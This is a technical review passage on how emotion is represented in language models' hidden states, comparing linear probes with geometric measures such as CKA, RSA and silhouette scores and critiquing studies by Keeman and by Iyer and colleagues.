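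$$\frac1M z^\top Xw-\frac b2\lVert w\rVert^2$$

The first term is large when the outputs line up with the target, and the second penalises large weights. The solution is

$$w^*=\frac{1}{Mb}X^\top z$$

With equal numbers of grief and rage stories, these weights are proportional to the difference between the two emotions' average hidden states. The outputs are $Xw^*=\frac{1}{Mb}XX^\top z$, where $XX^\top$ is the table of inner products between texts (the inner product of two vectors is their cosine similarity times the product of their lengths).

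Now do the same for a second network with hidden states $Y$, and measure how well the two sets of outputs agree by their inner product, $z^\top XX^\top YY^\top z/(Mb)^2$. Then average over all possible targets, treating the numbers assigned to different texts as uncorrelated and equally variable. The target drops out, and what remains is proportional to the trace of $XX^\top YY^\top$, the sum of its diagonal entries. Dividing by the corresponding quantities for each network with itself gives a score from 0 to 1, which is exactly linear CKA:

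$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(XX^\top YY^\top)}{\lVert XX^\top\rVert_F\,\lVert YY^\top\rVert_F}$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The same formula is the cosine between the two tables of inner products. So comparing similarities also summarises how much two networks' readouts agree.

Most of "all possible targets" are as arbitrary as labels assigned by tossing a coin for each text, and emotion labels get no special treatment. Harvey and colleagues note that researchers could instead average over a narrower set of targets or fix a single one, which would be closer to what an emotion probe does.

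The CKA readout also differs from an ordinary probe in how it treats faint signals. It multiplies the part of the target that lies along a given direction by the variance $v$ along that direction. Ridge regression, a common linear probe with an L2 penalty $\lambda$, multiplies that part by $v/(v+\lambda)$. In the original 1,000-dimensional example, the variance, including noise, is 10 along the emotion axis and 101 along the keyword axis. The CKA readout therefore passes on the keyword signal about ten times as strongly as the emotion signal. With $\lambda=1$, the ridge probe passes on 99% of the keyword signal and 91% of the emotion signal, because it gives the fainter signal larger weights.

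Suppose a second network has the same hidden states as the first, noise included, but without any difference between grief and rage. The accuracy of the best emotion probe falls from 99.9% to 50%, but the CKA between the two networks over a large collection of stories is still 0.996. If we instead keep the difference between grief and rage and remove the difference between stories with and without emotion words, CKA falls to 0.31.

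We can also replace the second network with a label, which turns CKA into a test of one predicted matrix, as in RSA. In the example, CKA is 0.08 with the emotion label as $Y$ and 0.94 with the keyword label, although a probe would decode both labels almost perfectly. A probe tests for one target and can amplify a faint signal, while the similarity score depends on all the hidden states and the strength of every signal in them. We can't convert either score into the other without more information about the space.

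### When every text points the same way

The hidden states of language models tend to share a large common component, so they all point in roughly the same direction. This is called anisotropy, and it makes cosine similarity less informative because it pushes every cosine towards 1.

Take two perpendicular vectors of length 1, whose cosine is 0. Add to both an offset of length 4 that is perpendicular to them. Their inner product is now 16 and each has length $\sqrt{17}$, so the cosine is $16/17=0.94$. In general, two vectors of length 1 with cosine $\rho$ and a shared perpendicular offset of length $c$ have the cosine

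$$\frac{c^2+\rho}{c^2+1}$$

An offset of 4 therefore shrinks every difference between cosines by a factor of 17. The gap of 0.1 between same-emotion and different-emotion pairs in the four stories would shrink to 0.006, and both averages would be about 0.96.

Gaps from different models are hard to compare for this reason. In the base version of Gemma-9B, Keeman found a cosine of 0.977 within emotions and 0.962 between them, a gap of 0.015. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama-8B, the cosines were 0.887 and 0.780, a gap of 0.107, which is seven times as large. But if a shared offset accounts for all of the similarity between different emotions, we can use the formula to undo its effect by dividing each gap by one minus the between-emotion cosine. The adjusted gaps are about 0.39 and 0.49, which are not very different. The assumption may well be wrong, and the only way to find out is to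 remove the offset and measure again.

Centring removes the offset, whatever its size, by subtracting the collection's average hidden state from each text's hidden state. It also removes anything else the vectors have in common, so it restores the original cosines only if the vectors without the offset average zero. In the four stories, centring turns the cosines of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.3 into −0.5, 0.25 and −0.75. The gap for emotion becomes 0.25 and the gap for wording becomes 1, which is still four times as large. Ordinary distances don't need centring, because an offset shared by two points cancels when we subtract one from the other.

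An offset affects RSA less than it affects the raw gap. If all the vectors have the same length, the formula above is a straight-line function of $\rho$, and a correlation doesn't change when one variable is multiplied by a positive constant or shifted. The four stories would therefore still score 0.97 and −0.28 with an offset of any size. Unequal lengths do distort RSA. With the same offset, two perpendicular vectors of length 2 have a cosine of $16/20=0.8$, compared with 0.94 for vectors of length 1, so texts far from the average look less alike than texts near it, whatever their emotions.

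Jeong compared emotion geometry across twelve small models and found an extreme case of anisotropy in the base version of Gemma-3 1B. Jeong measured anisotropy as the average cosine between twenty neutral sentences, such as "Today is Tuesday." It ranged from 0.491 in a Mistral model to 0.997 in the base Gemma model. The base Gemma model's emotion matrix correlated at only about 0.20 with that of every other model, including its own instruction-tuned version, while models from the other five families agreed well with one another.

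Jeong first tried to correct for this by subtracting a baseline from each matrix and dividing by its spread, then realised that this can't change the result, because Pearson's and Spearman's correlations both stay the same under such rescaling. A correction has to change the vectors before the cosines are calculated.

Jeong had already centred the emotion vectors, so the common offset can't be the direct cause of the low correlations. Rounding may be the cause. The model ran with 16-bit numbers, which hold about three significant digits, and if nearly all of a hidden state is common to every text, the differences between emotions are in the last digits. The model also became numerically unstable three layers after the one Jeong used, and Jeong says that a rerun at higher precision is needed. Another possibility is that a few strong directions vary between texts for reasons unrelated to emotion.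 The cosines in this model's matrix had a standard deviation of 0.333, compared with less than 0.13 in the base versions of the other families, which would fit that explanation. Jeong recommends reporting anisotropy next to every similarity score and distrusting scores from models with anisotropy above about 0.95. This threshold is a sensible warning sign, but it doesn't identify the cause of the problem.

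Some researchers go further than centring and remove the directions that vary most in unemotional text. Hollowell did this with 500 neutral dialogues, removing enough directions to account for half of their variance. One test used emotion vectors taken from the models' starting word vectors, before any layer had processed them. In the smaller Gemma 2 models, the main axis of these emotion vectors had almost no correlation with human ratings of pleasantness (0.03 to 0.07). Removing the neutral directions raised the correlation to about 0.5. It did not improve every correlation, however. In all six models, the second axis became less correlated with ratings of arousal, with the range falling from 0.19–0.33 to 0.13–0.18. The measured organisation can therefore depend heavily on which directions the researcher chooses to remove.

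### Which distance is the right one?

There is a more fundamental objection to that decision. Stretching the space changes which texts lie close together, and nothing in the hidden states identifies the correct scale for each direction. The claim that emotion organises the space is therefore true or false only relative to a metric, a rule for measuring distance, just as whether a shop is nearby depends on whether you are walking or driving.

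*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) generalises this idea by making the similarity of two representations depend on which transformations their reader can apply. Almudévar and Ortega took pairs of layers from 58 image-recognition networks and tried to reconstruct each layer from the other using a rotation, a rotation with one overall change of scale, or any linear map plus a shift. The more freedom they allowed, the more similar the layers appeared. RSA and CKA scores closely followed the similarity measured with a rotation and one change of scale ($R^2$ of 0.91 and 0.94, where 1 is a perfect fit). Researchers who choose RSA or CKA are in effect choosing a reader that can rotate the space and resize it evenly but can't stretch one direction more than another. Almudévar and Ortega tested this link only on simple fully connected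 networks, so it is unknown whether it holds as closely in language models.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), another way to compare two networks, can hide the difference between strong and faint signals. Harvey and colleagues show that it corresponds to readouts with no penalty on the size of the weights, so every direction counts equally, however little the hidden states vary along it. In the 1,000-dimensional example, removing either emotion or the keyword difference lowers the average squared CCA correlation from 1 to 0.999. CKA was 0.996 after removing emotion and 0.31 after removing the keyword difference. A researcher who used only CCA would have no reason to call wording more important than emotion.

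The best argument for a metric that takes signal strength into account is that, other things being equal, a model's later layers can use a strong signal more easily than a faint one. Their weights are finite and fixed once training ends, and a faint signal needs larger weights, which also amplify any noise in the same direction. Harvey and colleagues compare the penalty on weights to the resources a brain needs to build and maintain strong synapses. Llama and Gemma models also rescale each hidden state to a standard size before the next attention or feed-forward step, so what that step receives depends partly on the signal's strength relative to the rest of the vector.

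This reply justifies paying attention to scale, but it doesn't show that ordinary distance or cosine similarity is the correct metric. Training can give a faint direction large weights if that direction helps predict the next token. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix $W$, the relevant distance between two texts is $\lVert W(u-v)\rVert$, and each later layer has a different $W$.

A claim about organisation should therefore name its metric, and it is stronger if it also holds under other metrics. In the 1,000-dimensional example, the gap is 20 for keywords and 6 for emotion, so the emotion gap would be larger only under a metric that stretched the emotion axis more than 3.3 times as much as the keyword axis.

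## One study with both tests: stories with and without emotion words

Keeman ran linear probes and two geometric measures on the same hidden states, so the results can show whether those states are arranged by emotion in models where a probe decodes emotion well. The study covers Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each in a base version, trained only to continue text, and an instruction-tuned version, trained further to answer requests.

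### The two collections

The 80 texts with emotion words come from crowd-enVENT, a corpus Troiano, Oberländer and Klinger (2022) present in *Dimensional Modeling of Emotions with Appraisal Theories*. They paid 2,379 people online to recall an event that had caused a given emotion and to complete a sentence such as "I felt anger when". The corpus has 6,600 texts, which average 20 tokens. Keeman took ten texts for each of eight emotions. If the opening words were kept, many of these 80 texts contain their own emotion label.

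Some of the corpus's emotion labels only loosely match Keeman's. The corpus covers twelve emotions but not anticipation, and Keeman does not explain where the ten texts for anticipation came from. Keeman uses texts about trust for admiration, and texts about joy and surprise for ecstasy and amazement, although many of their writers may have felt something milder.

Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote the 96 stories without emotion words. They average 116 words, and each emotion has three topics with four stories per topic. Another 96 stories on the same topics are neutral. *AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) prints an emotional story and its neutral version from a larger collection that includes the original stories. In the rage story, a father finds his daughter's college fund empty and his brother's signature on six withdrawals. In the neutral version, the fund has grown by 4% and the brother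 has only co-signed the account. Both versions include the same family, papers and phone, and they are 82 and 81 words long.

No panel of readers rated the stories, either in the original study or in the larger collection. The label "rage" therefore records what the author intended, and other readers might call the father's reaction loathing or grief. Keeman argues that the models' near-perfect detection of emotional stories helps confirm that the stories are emotional. This argument uses the result to validate the stories, and it doesn't support the eight separate labels. Because one author wrote the stories, a probe might also learn how that author conveys each emotion. For example, the father picks up the phone, puts it down and picks it up again. If several rage stories used interrupted actions like this, a probe could identify them by that pattern.

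Each prompt began with two worked examples, labelled joy and sadness, and Keeman read the hidden states at the colon that ended the prompt. The examples contain emotion words even when the story does not. To test their effect, Keeman repeated the probes on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct without the examples. The score for telling emotional from neutral stories did not change, and the eight-way score rose from 0.934 to 0.938. Keeman reports no such check for the geometric measures. These may be more sensitive to the examples, because a long shared opening could make all the hidden states more alike.

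### Probe results

The probes that separated emotional stories from neutral ones had an AUROC of at least 0.999 in all six models. They reached this level between 9% and 38% of the way through the layers.

Since the emotional stories are also more vivid than the neutral ones, Keeman wrote 24 more texts that are vivid but unemotional, about subjects such as watchmaking and tidal flats. A probe trained on all 192 stories gave these texts an average probability of 0.04 of being emotional, and none scored above 0.5. This is good evidence that the probe is not just detecting vividness, though Keeman reports the result for only one model.

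Simple word counts don't explain the result either. In the follow-up paper, VADER, a program that rates sentiment from a word list, scored 192 emotional and 192 neutral stories. The reported test statistics imply that it separated the two sets with an AUROC of about 0.69, using words such as "death" and "wrong". A probe trained on the stories' own vocabulary, like Barenholtz's, would be a stronger baseline.

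In the vividness check, Keeman reports that some of the 24 texts scored above 0.5 at "L0 (token embeddings)", where the probe supposedly works from word statistics. But the colon's embedding is the same for every text, so a probe reading it could not tell the texts apart, as in Zhang and Zhong's chance-level result at depth 0. Either L0 comes after the first attention step, or the probe read something other than the colon there.

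The eight-way scores are lower on the stories than on the crowdsourced texts:

| Model | Crowd texts | Stories | Trained on crowd texts, tested on stories | Trained on stories, tested on crowd texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B base | 1.000 | 0.954 | 0.852 | 0.961 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.999 | 0.933 | 0.809 | 0.924 |
| Llama-3-8B base | 1.000 | 0.988 | 0.927 | 0.947 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.925 | 0.950 |
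| Gemma-2-9B base | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.943 | 0.958 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it (instruction-tuned) | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.921 | 0.956 |

Even the lowest score on the stories, 0.933, is far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. But the score may be somewhat too high, because neither the main text nor the appendices mention keeping stories on the same topic in one fold.

The probes trained on crowd texts avoid this problem because their training data included none of the stories. Their scores on the stories, 0.81 to 0.94, are the study's best evidence that emotion is linearly decodable without emotion words, although shared topics or other vocabulary could still account for part of those scores.

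In every model, probes trained on stories and tested on crowd texts scored higher than probes trained on crowd texts and tested on stories. Keeman takes this to mean that the stories provide "a purer, more generalizable emotion signal". A simpler explanation is that the crowd texts are easier to classify. We can correct for this by comparing each transfer score with the score of a probe trained and tested on the target collection. In the base version of Gemma-2-9B, a probe trained on crowd texts scores 0.943 on the stories, compared with 0.989 for one trained on stories, a loss of 0.046. In the other direction the loss is 0.042. After this correction, the advantage of training on stories shrinks from 1.5–3.5 percentage points to 0.4–2.2 in the four larger models, and from about 11 points to 5 or 6 in the two small ones. The asymmetry that remains in the small models could have several causes,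 including the larger number of stories (96 against 80) and their greater length.

Keeman's main conclusion is that models process emotion through two "dissociable" mechanisms. One detects emotional content without needing keywords, and the other sorts it into categories, partly by using keywords. The probe scores are weak evidence for this, because a single mechanism would probably also score lower on sorting texts into eight emotions than on separating emotional texts from neutral ones. Sorting is the harder task, and the probe had only 12 stories for each emotion, compared with 96 emotional and 96 neutral stories for the other task. Keeman reports no emotional-versus-neutral score for texts with emotion words, because the crowd texts have no neutral counterparts. Without that score, we can't tell whether removing the words leaves detection "untouched". Keeman also draws on activation patching,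 which tests whether a model uses the information.

Keido Labs, Keeman's laboratory, lists unfinished work in which detection and categorisation occupy perpendicular directions. Perpendicular directions alone would not be surprising, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are typically almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about ±0.016.

The follow-up paper offers another argument for two mechanisms. A ready-made emotion classifier picked the right category for only 5.2% of the keyword-free stories, compared with 82.5% of texts with emotion words. Random guessing among its seven categories would be right 14.3% of the time. But the classifier assigned "neutral" an average probability of 0.56 on the stories, so "neutral" was probably its top category for many of them, and that always counted as wrong. Some of the eight emotions, such as vigilance, also have no obvious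 equivalent among its categories. The low accuracy still shows that the classifier's output depends heavily on emotion words, but a linear probe on its hidden states might find the categories even without them.

### Emotion against text source

For the geometric tests, Keeman computed one silhouette score with the texts grouped by emotion and another with them grouped by source (crowd text or story). As before, the cosine gap uses only pairs of one crowd text and one story. The table also gives the layer where the eight-way probe did best on the crowd texts.

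| Model | Best probing layer | Silhouette by emotion | Silhouette by source | Cosine gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B base | 12 of 16 | 0.042 | 0.108 | 0.005 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 11 of 16 | 0.040 | 0.129 | 0.002 |
| Llama-3-8B base | 18 of 32 | 0.044 | 0.117 | 0.011 or 0.001 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 32 of 32 | 0.091 | 0.066 | 0.107 |
| Gemma-2-9B base | 33 of 42 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.015 or 0.024 |
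| Gemma-2-9B-it | 22 of 42 | 0.038 | 0.133 | −0.002 |

In four of the six models, the texts group more by source than by emotion. Keeman concludes that surface form, "whether keywords are present", dominates these models' geometry.

The evidence doesn't support the part about keywords, because the two collections differ in many other ways. The crowd texts are less than a fifth as long as the stories and are in the first person rather than the third. Many untrained writers produced the crowd texts by completing a set sentence, while one psychologist wrote all the stories. A model could separate the collections by any of these differences, even if it did not treat emotion words differently from other words.

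Troiano and colleagues had already replaced the emotion names with dots in 1,200 of the crowd texts ("I felt ... when I passed the exam") so that readers could try to guess the emotion. A researcher could run both versions of each text through a model, changing the emotion word while keeping the author, length and style almost the same. The researcher could also add a sentence such as "He was furious" to Keeman's stories. The silhouette for keywords would then measure the effect of keywords separately in each collection.

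The comparison is also uneven because it compares eight emotion groups with two source groups, which lowers the emotion score. If the eight emotions were equally far apart and Keeman used ordinary distances, a rough calculation gives emotion about 7% of the variance and source 11% to 14% in the four models where source scores higher. Emotion's actual share would have to be 1.6 to 2.1 times this estimate to match source's, which could happen if some emotions lie close together. Comparing emotions in pairs would resolve the question.

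Both flaws bias the comparison towards source, so they cast doubt on the result for the four models. Emotion still had the higher score in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the base version of Gemma-2-9B, so for those two models the finding that emotion separates the texts more than source does is fairly secure at the layer Keeman used.

Calling emotion the "primary organizing principle" of either space would still be too strong. By the same calculation, emotion accounts for about 15% of the variance in these two models and source for about 7%, so more than three quarters is due to other factors. Topic, the kinds of people involved or the model's likely answer might each account for more than emotion, but Keeman compared emotion only with source.

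The cosine gaps broadly agree with the silhouettes. Llama-3-8B-Instruct has by far the largest gap, at 0.107, and base Gemma-2-9B has the second largest. But Keeman reports some of the figures inconsistently. The main cosine table gives 0.011 for base Llama-3-8B and 0.015 for base Gemma-2-9B, while the appendix summary gives 0.001 and 0.024.

The size of the contrast between the two Llama-3-8B models depends on which figure is right. With the earlier adjustment for a shared offset, the gap is 0.49 in the instruction-tuned version. In the base version, it is 0.20 if the first figure is right and about 0.02 if the second is.

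The effect sizes have a more serious problem. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two means divided by a standard deviation, so it must have the same sign as the difference. But Keeman reports a gap of −0.002 and a *d* of +1.05 for Gemma-2-9B-it, and a gap of +0.002 and a *d* of −0.06 for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The effect sizes must come from a different calculation or contain an error. Until Keeman explains them, the *d* of 2.31 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct provides no evidence beyond its cosine gap.

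### Does instruction tuning rearrange the space?

Keeman answers that instruction tuning "reorganizes existing representations to cluster by emotion rather than surface features". Llama-3-8B fits this description. Its silhouette for emotion rises from 0.044 in the base version to 0.091 in the tuned version, while its silhouette for source falls from 0.117 to 0.066.

Gemma-2-9B shows the opposite change. After tuning, its silhouette for emotion falls from 0.089 to 0.038, and its silhouette for source rises from 0.072 to 0.133. Llama-3.2-1B changes little, shifting slightly towards source. Keeman calls Gemma "a notable exception" and suggests that the effect of tuning may depend on the model family. But only one of the three pairs, the large Llama, shows the proposed effect, and the small Llama belongs to the same family.

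The choice of layer may explain the conflict. Keeman measured the geometry "at peak probing layer" without saying which probe determined the peak. If it was the eight-way probe on crowd texts, the two versions of each larger model were measured at very different depths: the tuned Llama-3-8B at its last layer and its base version at layer 18 of 32; the tuned Gemma-2-9B at layer 22 of 42 and its base version at layer 33. In both families, the version measured deeper would then be the one organised more by emotion.

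Depth could plausibly have this effect because the last layer's hidden state at the colon directly determines the model's next word, so texts that will receive the same answer would tend to lie close together. Depth can't be the whole explanation, because the two 1B models were measured about 70% of the way through their layers and still grouped the texts by source. They were also the worst at recognising the emotion in the stories.

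The best probing layer is a poor guide to where to measure geometry. On the crowd texts, the probes reach an AUROC of 0.999 or 1.000 in all six models, so tiny differences determine which layer counts as best. Tak and colleagues also found that probe accuracy in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct barely improved after layer 10 of 16. Plotting both silhouettes at every layer, for the base and tuned versions together, would show whether tuning changed the geometry or only which layer Keeman selected.

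A probe on the stories scores 0.988 in the base version of Llama-3-8B and 0.981 in the tuned version, but the base model's hidden states group more by source and the tuned model's more by emotion. The Gemma scores are even closer, at 0.989 and 0.987, and the arrangements differ just as much. Whether or not tuning caused these differences, Keeman's measurements suggest that real models can have nearly equal probe scores and quite different arrangements of the texts. This is similar to the 1,000-dimensional example, where an ideal probe had the same accuracy before and after the space was stretched.

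### The same emotion across topics

Keeman's last geometric test uses only the stories. For each emotion, a permutation test checks whether stories about that emotion on different topics are more similar to each other than to stories about other emotions. Because all the stories come from the same source, this test avoids the main flaw of the silhouette comparison.

Six models and eight emotions make 48 tests. About two of them should give *p* < 0.05 by chance alone, so Keeman applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the results accepted as significant. None of the 48 results was significant after the correction. The two lowest *p*-values were both for grief, 0.006 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 0.004 in the base version of Gemma-2-9B, but each rose to 0.144 when corrected.

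Keeman reads the two grief results as "a directional signal" because they come from different model families. If the tests were independent, two or more p-values below 0.01 would occur by chance about 8% of the time. The two models that produced these results also have the higher silhouettes for emotion, but this is not separate confirmation because Keeman used the same stories in both analyses.

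Keeman attributes the lack of significant results to the small number of stories. According to simulations in the study, the test had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.009, but most observed gaps were between 0.001 and 0.005. Keeman estimates that about 12 stories per topic, instead of 4, would be enough.

This would not be enough for most of the gaps. The smallest detectable gap shrinks roughly with the square root of the sample size, so three times as many stories would lower it from 0.009 to $0.009/\sqrt3\approx0.0052$. That is still just above the largest of the typical gaps. The number of stories needed grows with the square of the improvement:

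| True gap | Increase in sample for an 80% chance of detection | Stories per topic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 3.2 times | 13 |
| 0.003 | 9 times | 36 |
| 0.001 | 81 times | 324 |

The last row would require almost 8,000 emotional stories. Averages over pairs of texts can sometimes gain precision faster than the square root of the sample size. But even if tripling the sample cut the detectable gap to a third, that gap would still be 0.003. Detecting it after correcting for 48 tests would require still more stories.

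The threshold of 0.009 can't apply to every model either. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average cosine was 0.956 between grief stories and 0.802 between grief and other stories. That gap of 0.154 is about 17 times the supposed threshold, yet its *p*-value was no lower than 0.006. If the gaps from shuffled labels roughly follow a normal distribution, their standard deviation must have been about 0.06, and a gap of 0.009 would have been too small to detect. The same calculation gives a standard deviation of about 0.011 for the base version of Gemma-2-9B. Each model needs its own power estimate, because cosines vary far more in some models than in others.

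The tests therefore don't support the claim that the stories group by emotion across topics, but they were too weak to count against it.

More topics would probably help more than additional stories on the same three. If bereavement stories strongly resemble each other, another one adds little information about grief in general. Keeman's larger collection doubles both, to six topics and 24 stories for each emotion. By the square-root rule, this would lower the 0.009 threshold to about 0.0064. The collection still has only four stories per combination of emotion and topic, although the original study recommended 12.

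Keeman also concedes there that with three or fewer topics, a representation of emotion cannot be cleanly distinguished from one of topic. Whether the emotions share topics matters more than the number of topics. For the original set, Keeman lists the topics only for grief. If each emotion had its own three topics, neither a probe nor a permutation test could separate emotion from topic. In the larger collection, every topic occurs with all eight emotions. A financial betrayal can lead to rage, grief or terror, and stories with the opposite outcome express the positive emotions, so the topic alone no longer identifies the emotion.

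## Twenty-eight emotion labels in Reddit comments

Keeman had only a few dozen texts of each kind, and one person wrote and labelled all the stories. Iyer and colleagues compared clustering with linear probes on 36,308 Reddit comments, which thousands of people wrote and a separate group of raters labelled. They wanted to know how finely the hidden states separate emotions, and whether 28 labels describe the arrangement of those states better than a handful of broad ones.

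### Three tests on the same comments

The comments come from the GoEmotions training set. Iyer and colleagues kept only those with exactly one of the 28 labels and ran them through seven instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with about 1 to 9 billion parameters. They also grouped the 28 labels into seven broader ones, and into four broader still. For example, a comment labelled "nervousness" is in the fear family at the seven-label level and is negative at the four-label level.

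They asked each model to name the emotion, grouped the hidden states with k-means, and trained L2-regularised linear probes on 70% of the comments, keeping 15% to set the penalty and 15% for the final test. The ranges below are across models:

| | 28 labels | 7 labels | 4 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own answer, macro F1 (six larger models, labels listed in the prompt) | 0.208–0.289 | 0.329–0.366 | 0.351–0.433 |
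| Linear probe, macro F1 (all seven models) | 0.360–0.404 | 0.514–0.556 | 0.623–0.654 |
| Clusters needed for 95% of the best AMI (all seven models) | 13–17 | 3–6 | 2–4 |

The models name emotions poorly. Without a list to choose from, they gave answers that fitted none of the 28 labels for 19% to 49% of the comments. For example, the smallest Llama answered "Positive Emotional State" to a comment labelled "love". With the list, the six larger models were right 21% to 27% of the time, while answering "neutral" to everything would have been right 35% of the time.

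Iyer and colleagues converted the answers from the 28-label task into sentiment labels, so that "grief" counted as "negative". In five of the six larger models, the converted answers scored higher than answers to a direct question about sentiment. Broad labels are easier to get right, so better scores on them don't show that a model represents emotion coarsely. Testing that requires examining the hidden states.

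### Twenty-eight clusters or two

When Iyer and colleagues ran k-means with 28 clusters, the clusters matched the 28 labels only weakly. Across models, AMI, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is a perfect match, peaked at 0.171 to 0.213, between 76% and 94% of the way through the layers. Larger models did not consistently score higher.

For comparison, *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) clustered language models' vectors for everyday nouns and compared the clusters with categories such as furniture and birds. The average AMI was about 0.55 at the best layer. Nouns are an easier case because those in different categories, such as "chair" and "robin", also differ in subject, whereas two angry comments may be about unrelated subjects, such as football and rent.

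Iyer and colleagues then varied the number of clusters from 2 to 35. The silhouette score, which measures how separate the clusters are, was highest at two clusters in all seven models. These two clusters largely follow valence. If we call one cluster positive and the other negative, the balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of positive and negative comments in the correct cluster) is 0.783 to 0.837.

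This is stronger evidence about organisation than Keeman's comparison with a single rival feature. K-means did not use the labels and could have split the comments by topic, length or style. Its split was instead related to valence, which suggests that valence, or something closely tied to it, influences these hidden states more than most other features do.

However, the balanced accuracy leaves out neutral and ambiguous comments, and the neutral ones alone make up 35% of the collection. The split was also less stable in some models than in others, with runs from different random starts agreeing almost perfectly in Gemma-2-2B (an ARI of 0.992) but less well in Llama-3.2-3B (0.685). Finding the highest silhouette at two clusters doesn't show that the comments form two separate groups, because a smooth scale from unpleasant to pleasant would give the same result.

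### What $k_{95}$ measures

The last row of the table is a measure that Iyer and colleagues call $k_{95}$. For each set of labels, it is the smallest number of clusters whose AMI reaches 95% of the best value in the sweep:

$$k_{95}=\min\Big\{k:\ \mathrm{AMI}(k)\ge 0.95\max_{2\le j\le 35}\mathrm{AMI}(j)\Big\}$$

They take the low values for the coarser labels as a sign that broad distinctions are easier to recover than fine ones. The values for sentiment do suggest that positive and negative emotions are at least partly separated in the space. If the two were mixed together, two to four clusters would be too few to recover sentiment nearly as well as a larger number could.

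The 13 to 17 clusters for the 28 labels are less informative, because some labels are so rare. The twelve rarest cover only about 11% of the comments. If the hidden states formed 28 perfect clusters, one per label, merging the clusters for those twelve labels into one would leave 17 clusters, and the AMI would still be 95% of its maximum. We could therefore expect a $k_{95}$ of about 17 even if the models separated all 28 emotions perfectly. The low AMI is much better evidence that the emotions do not form separate clusters.

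### Which emotions end up together

To see where the mismatch comes from, Iyer and colleagues calculated how often comments with different labels land in the same one of 28 clusters:

| The two comments have | Probability of sharing a cluster |
|---|---|
| The same label | 0.140–0.176 |
| Different labels from the same family | 0.050–0.060 |
| Labels from different families | 0.027–0.031 |

Labels from the same family shared clusters 1.7 to 2.2 times as often as labels from different families. In each model, randomly reassigning the labels to families 10,000 times never produced as large a difference. In every model, fear and nervousness were one of the three most strongly linked pairs out of 378, and grief and sadness were in the top eleven. Anger and disgust, which nearly coincided in Zhang and Zhong's maps, also shared clusters more than average, although they belong to different families.

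The joy family contains all twelve positive emotions, so 66 of the 86 pairs in the same-family average come from it. Iyer and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with equal weight for each family, and the difference grew in every model. But the fear family has only two labels, fear and nervousness, so that one pair now made up a fifth of the same-family average, even though only 85 comments are labelled "nervousness".

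A separate calculation on the average hidden state for each label also found that labels from the same family are more alike. These averages are not confined to a line from unpleasant to pleasant. Iyer and colleagues measured how many directions they occupy with the effective rank,

$$D=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big)$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the variance among the 28 averages that lies along the $i$-th principal component. If the averages lay on one line, $D$ would be 1, and if they spread equally in every available direction, it would be 27. The models scored roughly 8 to 12 at the layer where the clusters best matched the labels.

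Noise could account for some of this. The average over 39 grief comments differs somewhat from the true mean, as do the averages for the other rare labels, each in a different direction. If we shuffled the labels, only noise would separate the averages, yet a rough calculation from the group sizes gives an effective rank of up to about 12. A shuffled baseline would show how many of the 8 to 12 dimensions reflect emotion.

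Choi and Weber also found a high dimensionality, about 17 by a related measure, for 20 emotions in Gemma-2-9B. But they used classifier accuracies as the distances between emotions, and these averaged more than 0.9. Emotions that are all almost equally far apart produce a value near the maximum of 19, so the ceiling on accuracy may explain the result.

### Two readings of the weak clusters

Iyer and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor match with the 28 labels. The models may represent some of the finer distinctions only weakly, or they may represent them in a graded or hierarchical space, which k-means cannot show because it divides every space into separate groups.

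The probe results partly support the second explanation. A probe that always predicted "neutral" would have a macro F1 of about 0.02, so the probes' scores of 0.360 to 0.404 mean the hidden states carry a good deal of information about the 28 labels. Demszky and colleagues reached 0.46 by training all of BERT, an older language model, on GoEmotions. *Emo Pillars* raised this to 0.54–0.55 in a 2025 comparison of fine-tuned models. Both tests included comments with several labels, so their scores are only roughly comparable with the probes'.

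But the overall score is a poor measure of how well a probe separates the most similar emotions. BERT's F1 for nervousness was 0.35. If a probe with the same score stopped recognising nervousness, the macro F1 over 28 labels would fall by only about 0.01. The test set has only about six grief comments, so a few lucky or unlucky guesses can greatly change the score for grief. Iyer and colleagues point out that they did not train a probe to separate fear from nervousness. Even if such a probe succeeded, it would not show that the two emotions lie on a continuum.

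Other studies don't fill this gap for GoEmotions. Choi and Weber trained their pairwise classifiers only on comments that the model had labelled correctly, and for emotions with at least 100 such comments. Nervousness had 37 in Gemma-2-9B and 35 in Mistral-7B, so they left it out. *Beyond Semantics* (2026), a study of machine translation, dropped nervousness and grief for a similar reason.

The nearest test uses different texts. Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, probed Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, one of the seven models above, on short descriptions of emotional situations. They had 400 descriptions for each of ten emotions and compared each probe with a classifier that used only word frequencies:

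| Pair | Probe accuracy | Word-frequency accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Afraid or terrified | 60.3% | 61.4% |
| Angry or furious | 60.9% | 57.2% |
| Devastated or sad | 75.5% | 66.7% |
| Angry or lonely | 98.3% | 91.7% |

This supports the first explanation for some pairs. The hidden states were no better than the words for telling "afraid" from "terrified". The labels may be part of the reason, since two people could easily choose different words for the same fright. Bollepally and colleagues also averaged the hidden states over all the tokens and didn't ask the model for an emotion, which may have obscured distinctions that are clearer at the answer position.

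Probes and geometry also gave different pictures in their study. Probes separated distant pairs of emotions almost perfectly, but differences between the ten emotions accounted for at most about 8% of the total variance (the ratio of between-emotion to within-emotion variance was at most 0.086).

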